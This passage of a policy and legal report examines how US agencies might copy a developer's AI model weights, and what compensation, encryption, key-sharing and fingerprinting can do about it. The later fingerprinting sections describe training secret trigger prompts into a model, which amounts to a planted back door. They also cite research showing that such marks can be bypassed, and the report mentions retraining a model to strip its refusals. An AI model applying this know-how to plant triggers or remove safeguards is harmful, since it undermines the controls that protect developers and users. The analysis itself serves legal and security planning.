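An injunction couldn't limit the copies an agency made for its own servers, because the act doesn't restrict those copies. American judges also have no practical power over GCHQ. Once the weights were in Britain, a court could forbid American officials to send anything more, but it couldn't retrieve what they had already sent.

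### Payment for taking a secret

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had spent more than $23.6 million on the safety data it submitted to the EPA. Congress later allowed the agency to use such data when considering competitors' applications, and to publish much of it.

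The Court reasoned that the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret, so the owner loses its property once others may use the secret. It didn't matter that Monsanto could still use the data itself. But Monsanto could claim for only some of the data, depending on what the law had promised when it submitted them:

- Before October 1972, no law promised secrecy, so Monsanto had no claim.
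- From then until September 1978, the pesticide statute guaranteed confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets. Breaking that guarantee could be a taking.
- After September 1978, the statute warned companies how the EPA would use their data. Monsanto had accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell pesticides.

A developer that volunteered its weights for testing, under terms that let agencies share them, would be in a similar position to Monsanto after 1978 and would probably lose. A developer that relied only on the Trade Secrets Act would also have a weak case, because the Court said the act is not "a guarantee of confidentiality". A written assurance of confidentiality from the agency could therefore be worth a lot of money.

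A developer ordered to hand over its weights has a stronger argument, since nobody offered it a benefit in exchange. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers when it required them to hand over part of their crop. The Court rejected the government's argument that the growers had accepted this requirement by choosing to sell raisins, because it did not consider ordinary commerce a special benefit like Monsanto's pesticide permits.

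It is less clear whether a developer loses its property if an agency keeps the copy secret. *Monsanto* says the owner loses its property when others are allowed to use the secret, and an agency running the model is using it. But the Court also said the secret's value lies in the owner's advantage over competitors. The NSA doesn't sell AI services, so it could argue that its internal use left this advantage intact. The developer could answer that the NSA would otherwise have been a paying customer.

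A developer that wins a takings claim normally gets money, not an injunction. Monsanto won an injunction at trial, but the Supreme Court reversed it because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. This rule applies only to a taking "duly authorized by law". In 1952, the Court upheld an order ending President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because no statute authorized the seizure. A developer that thought an order for its weights exceeded the Defense Production Act could seek an injunction on the same ground, preferably before handing them over.

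If officials leaked the weights through carelessness, the developer might instead use the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for some wrongful acts by its employees. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit allowed a drug company, Jerome Stevens, to pursue such a claim after the FDA put the company's trade secrets on a public website. The Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, so it would be little help against a leak from an ally. A separate statute provides compensation for disclosures made through foreign aid.

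### Why it matters whether weights have copyright

Copyright would help a developer more than trade secret law in one respect, because it covers copying itself. An agency that made fifty copies when its license allowed one would infringe the copyright even if no outsider saw them.

Section 1498 of Title 28 governs claims against the government for infringing patents and copyrights. Under the statute, as quoted in the Federal Circuit's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025), a copyright owner's "exclusive action" is a suit in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The owner can't get an injunction, so the government can, in effect, copy the work without permission and litigate the compensation later.

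The section also protects contractors that infringe while working for the government with its authorization or consent. Knobbe Martens' *Scope of Government Contractor Immunity from Patent Infringement Further Defined* (2026) describes a February ruling that shielded AeroVironment, which had built a Mars helicopter for NASA, from an inventor's patent suit. If a rival AI company copied a developer's weights at the Army's request, the developer would have to bring its copyright claim against the United States. The developer could still sue the rival for breaching the rival's own contract, if that contract let the developer enforce it.

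Courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights at all. A developer's engineers use plenty of judgment in choosing the training data and the model's design, but a computer program sets the individual numbers. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture made by AI, the D.C. Circuit held that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The government could cite this ruling against a developer, though a court might find enough human creativity in the engineers' choices.

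Copyright protects the human-written software that runs the model more clearly than it protects the weights. If an agency copied this software along with the weights, the developer could sue over the software and use those copies to help show how far the model had spread. But compensation for a small program might be far less than the value of the weights.

If copyright doesn't protect the weights and no contract limits copying, the developer could claim for the original taking but may have no separate remedy for extra copies that stay inside the agency.

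### What the government has paid for extra copies

The German company Bitmanagement sold the US Navy a program for viewing three-dimensional images of its bases. Under a license agreed in 2012, the Navy could install the program widely, but only 20 people could use it at once. From 2013 the Navy made it available on more than 429,000 computers. A separate tracking program was supposed to enforce the 20-user limit but failed to do so. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that the Navy had infringed Bitmanagement's copyright.

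Bitmanagement wanted $200 for each of 429,567 copies, or $85,913,400. The trial judge instead worked out what license the two sides would have agreed on just before the infringement began. From usage records and the company's past prices, he concluded that the Navy would have bought 597 individual licenses at $200 each and 100 shared licenses at $350:

(597 × $200) + (100 × $350) = $154,400.

That is about 36 cents a copy. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. USA* (2022), the Court of Federal Claims also allowed compensation for the delay in payment. The Federal Circuit upheld the award in January 2025, explaining that compensation depends on what the owner lost, not what the government gained. Bitmanagement also had a weak bargaining position because its revenue was falling by about half each year and it was selling few licenses.

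The **4DD Holdings** case is a closer parallel for weights on a secure network. In 2013 the Defense Department licensed Tetra, 4DD's program for combining medical records, for 64 processor cores and 50 users. The license allowed one backup copy. Tetra could normally alert 4DD when someone activated a copy, but officials considered that feature a security risk, so 4DD had to rely on the government to count the copies.

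According to the Court of Federal Claims in *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2023), nobody told the government's contractor about the limit on copying. The contractor's engineers made thousands of copies through routine work such as backing up systems and cloning virtual computers, and they carried some across an air gap on USB drives. 4DD built a website for tracking installations, but the official responsible for the license never looked at the site.

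When 4DD complained, another official ordered the copies at a government test center deleted. The two officials then told 4DD they had "verified" the number of installations there, although one of them had made up that number as a placeholder. 4DD accepted about $1.7 million for 168 extra cores and gave up further claims.

The judge canceled that release because the government had misrepresented the facts, and ordered the government to pay about $1.1 million of 4DD's legal fees for destroying evidence. An expert reconstructed the missing copies from about 2 million documents. The judge found that the government had exceeded its license by 290,334 cores and 171,421 users.

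4DD had asked for more than $5 billion and won $12.7 million, or about $44 per extra core, compared with a list price of $24,000. In July 2026, the Federal Circuit sent the award back for reconsideration in *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States*. The trial judge had reduced the price partly because the department later abandoned Tetra, which neither side could have foreseen when the infringement began. But the appeals court approved basing the award on an imaginary negotiation instead of the contract price. It also ruled that the government never owes extra damages for infringing deliberately.

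4DD has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that two real negotiations had already established Tetra's market price (Mealey's, *Software Makers* (2026)). The law firm Wiley says the correction could meaningfully increase 4DD's award, but warns other licensors that the government often has the advantage in a hypothetical negotiation (*Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026)).

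Apptricity, a Texas company, did better by settling. It had licensed logistics software to the Army for five servers and 150 devices. According to the company, the Army put the software on 93 servers and more than 9,000 devices, and Apptricity found out only when an Army official mentioned the number of devices. The company sought about $224 million. In November 2013 it announced that the government would pay $50 million, about 22% of its claim.

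The Army was using Apptricity's software in real operations, whereas most of the Navy's copies of Bitmanagement's program went unused and the Defense Department never got Tetra past development. A developer whose model analysts use every day would have a similar advantage, though Apptricity's settlement doesn't show what a judge would have awarded.

### The Inslaw affair

Another software company, Inslaw, fought the Justice Department for more than a decade and got nothing. In 1982 the department hired it to install PROMIS, a program for tracking prosecutors' cases, in US attorneys' offices. The government had paid for early versions, but Inslaw said it had funded later improvements itself, and that the department took them without paying and pushed the company into bankruptcy.

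Inslaw and its supporters also alleged that officials had passed the program to other agencies and to foreign intelligence services, including Israel's. In some versions of the story, the program had a hidden feature that let American or Israeli spies read the users' data.

In 1987 bankruptcy judge George Bason ruled that the department had taken the improved software by "trickery, fraud and deceit". He later set compensation at about $6.8 million, and a district judge largely agreed with him. In 1991 the D.C. Circuit threw out these rulings because the bankruptcy court had no jurisdiction over the dispute, without settling who owned the improvements.

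Official investigators then reached different conclusions. The House Judiciary Committee's 1992 report, which Republicans opposed, found strong evidence for Bason's account and called for an independent counsel. The committee took the stories about foreign distribution seriously but couldn't confirm them. Nicholas Bua, a retired federal judge whom the attorney general had appointed to investigate, reported in 1993 that he found no credible evidence of a plot to steal the software.

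The Senate asked the Court of Federal Claims whether the government owed Inslaw anything. After a trial, Judge Christine Miller found in 1997 that it did not. She concluded that the department had unlimited rights in the software it received, and that Inslaw had not proved that it owned the improvements. A review panel upheld her findings in 1998.

Miller's finding carries the most weight on the question of money, because she examined ownership in a court that had the authority to decide it. The allegations about foreign spies remain unproven. The case shows why a developer should keep proof of exactly what it delivered, who paid for it and which restrictions applied.

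### If the copies are secret

4DD had its own website for tracking installations, and Apptricity benefited from an official's remark. A developer whose weights are on a classified network may have no similar evidence of copying, and suspicion is not enough to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was intercepting their communications or was about to.

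A developer can also lose a claim by waiting too long. Section 1498 bars compensation for copyright infringement that happened more than three years before the suit, not counting time an agency spends considering a written claim. The developer must file most other claims in the Court of Federal Claims within six years. Courts sometimes extend that limit when the government has concealed the facts, but the developer still has to discover them. Section 1498 also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, so it wouldn't cover copies that GCHQ made in Britain.

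If the developer sues, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege. Under *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the head of a department can ask a court to exclude evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. If the judge accepts the claim, the court excludes the evidence even if the developer badly needs it.

This happened to Crater Corporation, which accused the manufacturer Lucent of using its design for an underwater fiber-optic connector in secret government work. Section 1498 ended the patent claim against Lucent, and the government then invoked the privilege to withhold evidence on the remaining claims. In 2005 the Federal Circuit accepted the privilege but ruled that the trial judge should have worked out what Crater's secrets were before dismissing the trade secret claim.

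In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a case about a canceled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when the privilege makes a fair trial impossible, judges should leave both sides of a government contract where they are. For a developer, this could mean the agency keeps the weights and pays nothing more.

The privilege is less of an obstacle to a claim over the first handover. Unless the order was classified, a developer can prove from its own records that it delivered the weights and what they were worth. It needs the government's evidence mainly to show where the copies went afterward. So a developer might do better to sue promptly over the original taking than to wait for proof of sharing that may never appear. In that suit, it could argue that the compensation should cover the government's right to share the weights.

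### What is lost control worth?

The software cases were mostly about unpaid license fees. Suppose an agency has a license to run one copy of a model for $20 million a year, but it makes 50 copies and runs four. A court that followed *Bitmanagement* might award fees only for the three extra copies the agency ran, or $60 million a year. Fees for all 49 extra copies would be $980 million a year.

A developer might not care much about the fees. It would worry more that each new holder is another place from which someone could steal the weights. Suppose the agency sends copies to ten contractors and allies, and each adds a 1 percent chance of theft in the coming year. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost sales, the sharing adds an expected loss of roughly

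10 × 0.01 × $2 billion = $200 million.

If nobody has stolen the weights by trial, the developer can't point to any lost sales. Its best argument would be that it would have demanded about $200 million in a hypothetical negotiation before allowing the agency to share them. The 2026 ruling in *4DD* gives this argument some support, because a court must set the price as of the date the infringement began and can't lower it for later events that nobody could have foreseen. The government could answer that years without a theft show that the risk was always small.

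If someone steals the weights, the developer could lose a great deal, but it would have to prove that the thief got them from a government copy rather than its own servers. It would also have to prove how much the secret was still worth. A newer model might replace the stolen one within months, and a lawsuit can take much longer than that. 4DD sued in 2015 and still has no final award.

The imaginary negotiation also depends on each side's alternatives. In *4DD*, a cheaper program that could do some of the same work weakened the owner's position, and the government could likewise cite rival models. But an agency that had called a model essential to national defense to compel its transfer would struggle to argue later that the model was worth little.

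Some developers would refuse to share at any price, perhaps because they object to how an ally might use the model. A court would still set a price for their permission, because the imaginary negotiation assumes a willing seller.

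## Can technical measures stop or trace further copying?

Once copies exist, a court can only award money for them, so a developer that objects to sharing would rather make the copies useless. Whether it can depends mostly on who holds the decryption keys and who controls the hardware. If the developer delivers encrypted weights and keeps the key, an agency can copy the file but can't run the model. If the agency has the key, or can extract the decrypted weights from a machine, it has a plaintext copy, and the remaining technical limits are mostly ones the government imposes on itself.

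A widely used form of encryption has a 256-bit key, which is 32 bytes and fits on a slip of paper. That makes the key easier to guard than a 2-terabyte file, but also easier to steal. The administrator of a running server remains a harder problem, because that person can read the decrypted weights.

### How confidential computing protects weights

Confidential computing deals with this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area, which the machine's own administrators can't normally read. The chipmaker Nvidia publishes a design for developers that want to install a secret model in a customer's data center. It works roughly like this:

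1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them with a package of approved software for running the model.
2. The customer starts the software in a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off computer within the server whose memory the processor encrypts.
3. The hardware produces a signed report with a digest of the software it has loaded, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. Engineers call this remote attestation.
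4. A key server compares the report with a list of approved hardware and software. If they match, it sends the decryption key to that virtual machine.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and starts answering questions.

The AI chips need protection too, because they do most of the computation. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, which describes a similar design, notes that protecting the model on the main processor is not enough.

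Suppose an Army administrator copies the encrypted file to a contractor's server. That server can't produce a matching report, so the key server doesn't send the key and the file stays unreadable. But if the list approves a type of server instead of particular machines, a contractor with the same equipment and software might also get the key. A developer that wants to limit the number of working copies should list each machine.

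The design also prevents an agency from retraining the model, for example to remove its refusals, unless the approved software allows it. An agency that wants a model "without any safeguards", as a Pentagon official put it in February, would have good reason to reject the design.

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* says the design does not protect against flaws in the software that runs the model or against a dishonest administrator of the key server. Physical possession of the hardware also weakens the guarantee. The agency has to trust the developer's software package too, because a malicious package could leak the agency's questions. Nvidia suggests that customers with demanding security needs consider reviewing the source code or hiring an outside auditor.

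### Gemini on customers' own machines

Google already sells its closed Gemini models for use in customers' buildings. In August 2025 it made them generally available on a version of its Distributed Cloud that is air-gapped (not connected to outside networks), according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists several Singapore government agencies among the early users.

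Google also offers a connected version, which gives it much tighter control. The customer buys a specified Dell server with eight Nvidia AI chips, and a Google technician installs the software. The server must stay in constant contact with Google. If contact fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the confidential virtual machines shut down until it is restored, according to Google Cloud's *How it works*. A customer that copied the disks would get nothing useful from them, but a broken cable could also cut off its access to the model.

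In April 2026 Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, announced a disconnected version of Gemini on a similar server. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, described it in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The weights exist only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protections, the machine shuts down, records the violation and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To get a newer model, the customer connects briefly over a private line or swaps the whole server.

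These are a vendor's claims about a product that was then in preview. It is unclear how a disconnected machine gets its model back after a power cut. The machine may keep an encrypted copy on disk, along with a way to unlock it. If a technician has to reload the model instead, the vendor would have a good deal of control over whether the customer can keep using it.

Other closed models may soon be available this way. In May 2026 Nvidia announced a preview of Gemini 3.0 on newer Dell servers and said that the AI developer SpaceXAI would bring its latest models to customers' premises under similar protection. Developers can therefore put weights in a government building without giving up the file, but it isn't known whether OpenAI used a similar method for the copy on Venado.

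### Can a developer's key survive the ban on kill switches?

The military has reason to dislike a model that needs a company's permission to start. Section 2(c) of NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, requires national security agencies to make sure that companies and adversaries lack "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" AI systems that the agencies' people depend on for missions. Google's connected server would not meet this requirement, because a developer that ran the key server could disable the model by refusing to release the key, and so could a foreign hacker who broke into the server.

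The rule covers what a company is able to do, whatever it intends. But the memorandum lets agencies enforce the rule "through contractual clauses or other means", and a clause can only forbid a company to use an ability, not remove it. An official could therefore let the developer keep the key if the developer promises never to withhold it, though a cautious official would probably want the key.

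The memorandum may also allow technical controls that the government has approved. It forbids companies to "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system, but it is unclear whether approval would also permit them to disable one. The White House's *Fact Sheet* applies the approval condition to both, saying that no entity may disable, degrade or modify a system "without prior approval". On this reading, an agency could agree in advance to controls such as a key that works only on listed machines or expires on a set date.

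A developer could also point out that section 2(c) requires security measures to keep AI systems confidential, and that encrypting the weights would help do this. The rule also might not apply to a copy that an agency is only testing, because it covers systems that people depend on for missions.

Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, but they may grant waivers of up to a year. In *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026), former officials said the memorandum grew out of the dispute with Anthropic. An agency that agreed to a developer-held key would risk repeating that dispute. The Pentagon also has other suppliers, having announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their technology on classified networks.

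In March, Anthropic executive Ramasamy told a court that the company "does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff can't log into a military system to change the models, according to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). In April, Anthropic told a court that it also has no visibility into its technology once the Pentagon has deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). These statements are a good answer to the charge that Anthropic could sabotage an operation, but they also mean that Anthropic would probably not notice if the Pentagon copied the weights.

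### Could someone else hold the key?

One compromise is escrow, in which an independent party keeps the decryption key and gives it to the agency if the developer goes bankrupt or refuses to fulfill the contract. But once the agency has the key, it can decrypt every copy it holds. Escrow therefore only delays the agency from getting a plaintext copy, and officials might not accept even a short delay during a war.

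Another option is to divide the key into shares. If the agency and the developer each held one share and both were needed to rebuild the key, the developer would still have a veto. If a custodian held a third share and any two were enough, the agency and the custodian could rebuild the key without the developer.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose the key is the number 7. Draw the line y = 7 + 3x, and give each party one point on it:

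- the developer gets (1, 10);
- the agency gets (2, 13);
- the custodian gets (3, 16).

The agency and the custodian can work out that the line rises by 3 for each step, so its height at x = 0 is 13 − (2 × 3) = 7. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so nobody can find the key from one share. Real systems use far larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock.

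| Who holds the key | Can the developer alone stop the model? | Can the agency decrypt the weights alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | No |
| The agency | No | Yes |
| An escrow agent | Only until the agent releases the key | Yes, after the release |
| Agency and developer, both needed | Yes | No |
| Any two of agency, developer and custodian | No | No |

The two-of-three arrangement seems best in theory, but how well it works depends on who the custodian is. Another federal agency would take orders from the same president. A private firm would be a commercial entity under section 2(c), and it could disable the model by siding with the developer. Any arrangement that prevents the agency from decrypting the weights alone also allows someone outside the agency to refuse to help.

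A better compromise is to require consent from the developer or the custodian to add servers, but not to keep running the model on approved ones. The developer would approve, say, twenty servers and some spares, and each would store the key in its protected hardware and restart without anyone's permission. This would keep the agency from quietly setting up a copy elsewhere, while giving the developer no way to switch off the existing system. Officials might still object that a war could require more servers than anyone had planned for.

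Google is planning something similar for European customers. The Taiwanese report *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) says that Google intends to bring Gemini to a cloud service that local partners operate. The partners can run the service for up to 12 months without any connection to Google, and can block Google's updates. They or their customers can also hold the root keys, but the keys protect the customer's data, not the weights. Google has not said when Gemini will be available there.

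All these arrangements require the developer and the government to agree. An agency that could order a developer to hand over its weights would presumably also demand the key or the decrypted file. It might accept less if it wanted the developer's help running the model or wanted to buy the next one.

### What the government could do to limit its own copies

An agency with an unencrypted copy of the weights can still make it hard for its staff to duplicate them without permission. Officials could set common rules for this in the joint strategy that NSPM-11 orders, which must include "baseline AI security practices" and is due for White House review by October 3, 2026. That passage of the memorandum doesn't mention copying.

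**Limits on outbound data** suit weights well, because a model's answers are tiny compared with the model. Suppose 1,000 analysts each get 100 answers a day, at 5 kilobytes an answer. That is 500 megabytes a day. If the agency limited the server to sending out 1 gigabyte a day, someone smuggling out a 2-terabyte file over the network would need

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte a day = 2,000 days,

or about five and a half years, compared with 27 minutes on an unrestricted 10-gigabit link. Compressing the weights to half their size would still leave a transfer of nearly three years. The limit doesn't help if an administrator can change it or plug in a drive.

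For that reason an agency could require two people to approve any export of the weights or any change to the limit. The NSA announced a two-person rule for its system administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden, an administrator employed by a contractor, took a large number of classified files. Such a rule stops one dishonest employee, but it doesn't stop an agency from sharing the weights as a matter of policy, since both people would then approve.

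Agencies have long numbered the copies of some highly classified paper documents, so that an inspector can ask to see copy 4 of 10. A similar register for weights would need to list every copy, including backups, with the machine that holds it and the person responsible for it. An inspector could use the register to find out which authorized copies were missing, but not whether someone had made an unauthorized one. Access logs could help detect unauthorized copies if the server sent them to a separate system that its own administrators couldn't edit. Someone would also have to read the logs, and in the 4DD case the responsible official never looked at the tracking website.

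Hosting one model for all agencies would do more to limit copying than any of these measures, because the other agencies would have no file to lose. If six agencies each kept a working copy and a backup, there would be twelve files to guard, compared with two for a single hosted model and its backup. The software for this exists. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes a gateway that directs each query to a suitable model, gives urgent users priority and logs every query.

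A host agency could cut off the others, and section 2(c) wouldn't forbid that, because it restricts companies and adversaries. The main drawbacks are practical. A ship or a forward base may have no reliable connection, and an agency may not want another agency's administrators to see its questions. So some agencies would still have a good argument for having their own copy.

### How to mark a set of weights

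A developer that can't prevent copying may still want to recognize a copy later. Researchers call the marks that make this possible fingerprints or watermarks.

To embed one, a developer can choose a few secret questions with odd answers and train the model a little more until it gives those answers. It might teach the model to name a particular invented person when asked about the harvest on an invented island. To check a suspect model, the developer asks the questions and counts the planned answers. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 100 chance of giving each answer, and the chances were independent, the probability of five matches would be

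(1/100)⁵ = 1 in 10 billion.

Other methods embed a mark in different ways. *FPEdit* (2025) changes selected parameters directly and uses secret questions that resemble ordinary ones. *CTCC* (2025) spreads the trigger over several turns of a conversation. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) generates the changes to the weights from a written description, which could make it easy to give every copy a different mark.

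A developer can also identify a model without altering it, by comparing its internal computations with the original's. This normally requires access to the suspect model's weights, whereas the developer can ask secret questions through an ordinary account.

### Do the marks survive?

Someone with a marked copy may change it, either to remove the mark or in the course of ordinary work. Researchers therefore measure how often the model still gives the planned answers after fine-tuning, merging and compression.

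Fine-tuning erases some marks and barely affects others. *KinGuard* (2026) fine-tuned marked models on about 6,000 to 52,000 examples. An older mark called Chain&Hash disappeared, while KinGuard's own mark held up better than its rivals in every model. Most models in the *Prompt2Fingerprint* tests kept their marks almost perfectly. For models with no added mark, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared Llama 2, an older Meta model with 7 billion parameters, with further-trained versions of it. Its similarity score stayed close to 1, the maximum, for every version, while two methods that compare the parameters themselves did clearly worse on some.

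Merging combines two models of the same design, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. If a parameter is 0.50 in the marked model and 0.30 in an unmarked one, a merge that gives the marked model 90 percent of the say produces

(0.9 × 0.50) + (0.1 × 0.30) = 0.48.

At 10 percent, the result is 0.32, and little of the marked model remains. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tested its fingerprints across this whole range, from 10 to 90 percent. *KinGuard* used four methods to merge a marked Llama 2 with a model trained for mathematics, and nearly 100 percent of its planned answers survived at every ratio tested. Chain&Hash and another older mark quickly disappeared. *FPEdit*'s mark weakened as the share of the unmarked model grew.

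Merging is less of a worry for a secret frontier model than for the public models in these tests. A thief would need a second model of the same design, which the developer has probably never released. An agency that had received several versions from the developer could more easily merge them.

The two common forms of compression are quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, and pruning, which deletes some parameters. Marks generally survive quantization. *FPEdit* kept nearly all its planned answers, and *Prompt2Fingerprint* found that its marks still worked. Pruning does more damage to some marks. *CTCC* found that ProFlingo resisted pruning poorly, although it had coped better with merging and fine-tuning. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tests its own check on models that have lost 20 and 50 percent of their parameters.

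These results are encouraging, but the tests were limited. *FPEdit* used models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, and the illustrative 2-trillion-parameter model is at least 250 times larger. *KinGuard* and *CTCC* used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of adjustments. An agency retraining a model on years of intelligence reports might change it far more.

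Most of the tests also leave out determined attempts to defeat the mark. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) found that a hostile host could completely bypass ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful. A mark is therefore much more likely to identify a careless holder than a determined intelligence service.

### What a mark can prove

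A mark doesn't prevent anyone from copying or running the weights. It helps only after somebody finds a suspect model and can test it. If a contractor offers a stolen model through a public website, the developer can ask it the secret questions the same day, but the developer won't be able to test a copy that GCHQ gives to another intelligence service on a closed network.

An identical mark in every copy shows that a leaked model came from the developer but not who leaked it. To prove in court that a leak came from the government, the developer should give the government's copy its own unique mark before delivery. The agency could also give each recipient a different mark, so that a leaked file could be traced to the Army or a particular contractor. These marks would also have to survive even if two recipients compared their copies to find and remove them.

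Even then, a mark shows only which copy leaked. Investigators would need access logs to tell whether an Army employee sold the file or a foreign hacker broke into the Army's server.

A model marked with a planned answer to a secret prompt technically has a back door, which is awkward for a military supplier. Even a harmless back door looks bad when the Pentagon is accusing a company of being able to sabotage its systems, and Anthropic has told a court that it keeps no back door. A developer should tell the agency that the mark exists and let a trusted official test it, although this makes the mark easier to remove. A developer worried about appearances could instead rely on the model's natural fingerprint.

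### Models made from the weights

An agency may also use the weights to make a new model, called a derivative model. If it trains the developer's model on classified reports, the new model may be able to reproduce parts of those reports, so the agency can't send the new weights back to the developer as an ordinary file. A few of the developer's employees might have the right clearances, but they would also need a reason to see the model, and the company couldn't use it in its business.

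A license term requiring the return of all copies therefore doesn't work for a retrained model. The developer can ask for destruction instead, but it would have to take the agency's word that the model was destroyed. Checking the model for the developer's mark would also be difficult, because the questions put to the model, its answers and the machine it runs on could all be classified.

Agencies can reduce the problem by keeping their changes separate. A table of weights with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million numbers. A LoRA adjustment of rank 32, the size used in *The Shape of Ownership*, replaces changes to the whole table with two thin ones:

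2 × 8,192 × 32 = 524,288 numbers,

or about 0.8 percent as many. The agency could classify this small file and leave the developer's weights untouched. When the license ended, it could delete the original and keep the adjustments, which do nothing without it. But engineers often fold the adjustments into the weights for convenience, and full retraining sometimes gives better results.

Distillation trains a new model to imitate another model's answers without copying its weights. The new model is usually weaker, but it can be good enough for a particular job. NSPM-11 treats distillation by outsiders as a threat, and section 4(c) directs agencies to help American companies defend against "malicious distillation attacks". The memorandum doesn't address whether an agency may distill a model it has obtained.

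Outbound data limits that would hold back the weights for years barely slow distillation, which trains another model to imitate the original's answers. A million answers of about 4 kilobytes each come to 4 gigabytes, which could leave the server in four days under the limit described earlier. Cloud-only terms such as OpenAI's keep the weights from an agency but would not by themselves stop it from saving the answers. The developer might notice a million unusual queries to its own service, but nobody outside the agency would see queries to a copy the agency runs itself. With its own copy, the agency could also record the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, which makes the imitation easier to train.

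The developer's marks would probably not survive in a new model trained on the original's answers. The new model would learn the secret answers only if someone happened to ask the original the secret questions, and its internal design might be completely different. An agency could delete every copy of the weights when its license required and keep using the new model. The developer's best protection is a license that forbids training other models on the original's answers, or at least puts any such model under the same limits as the weights.
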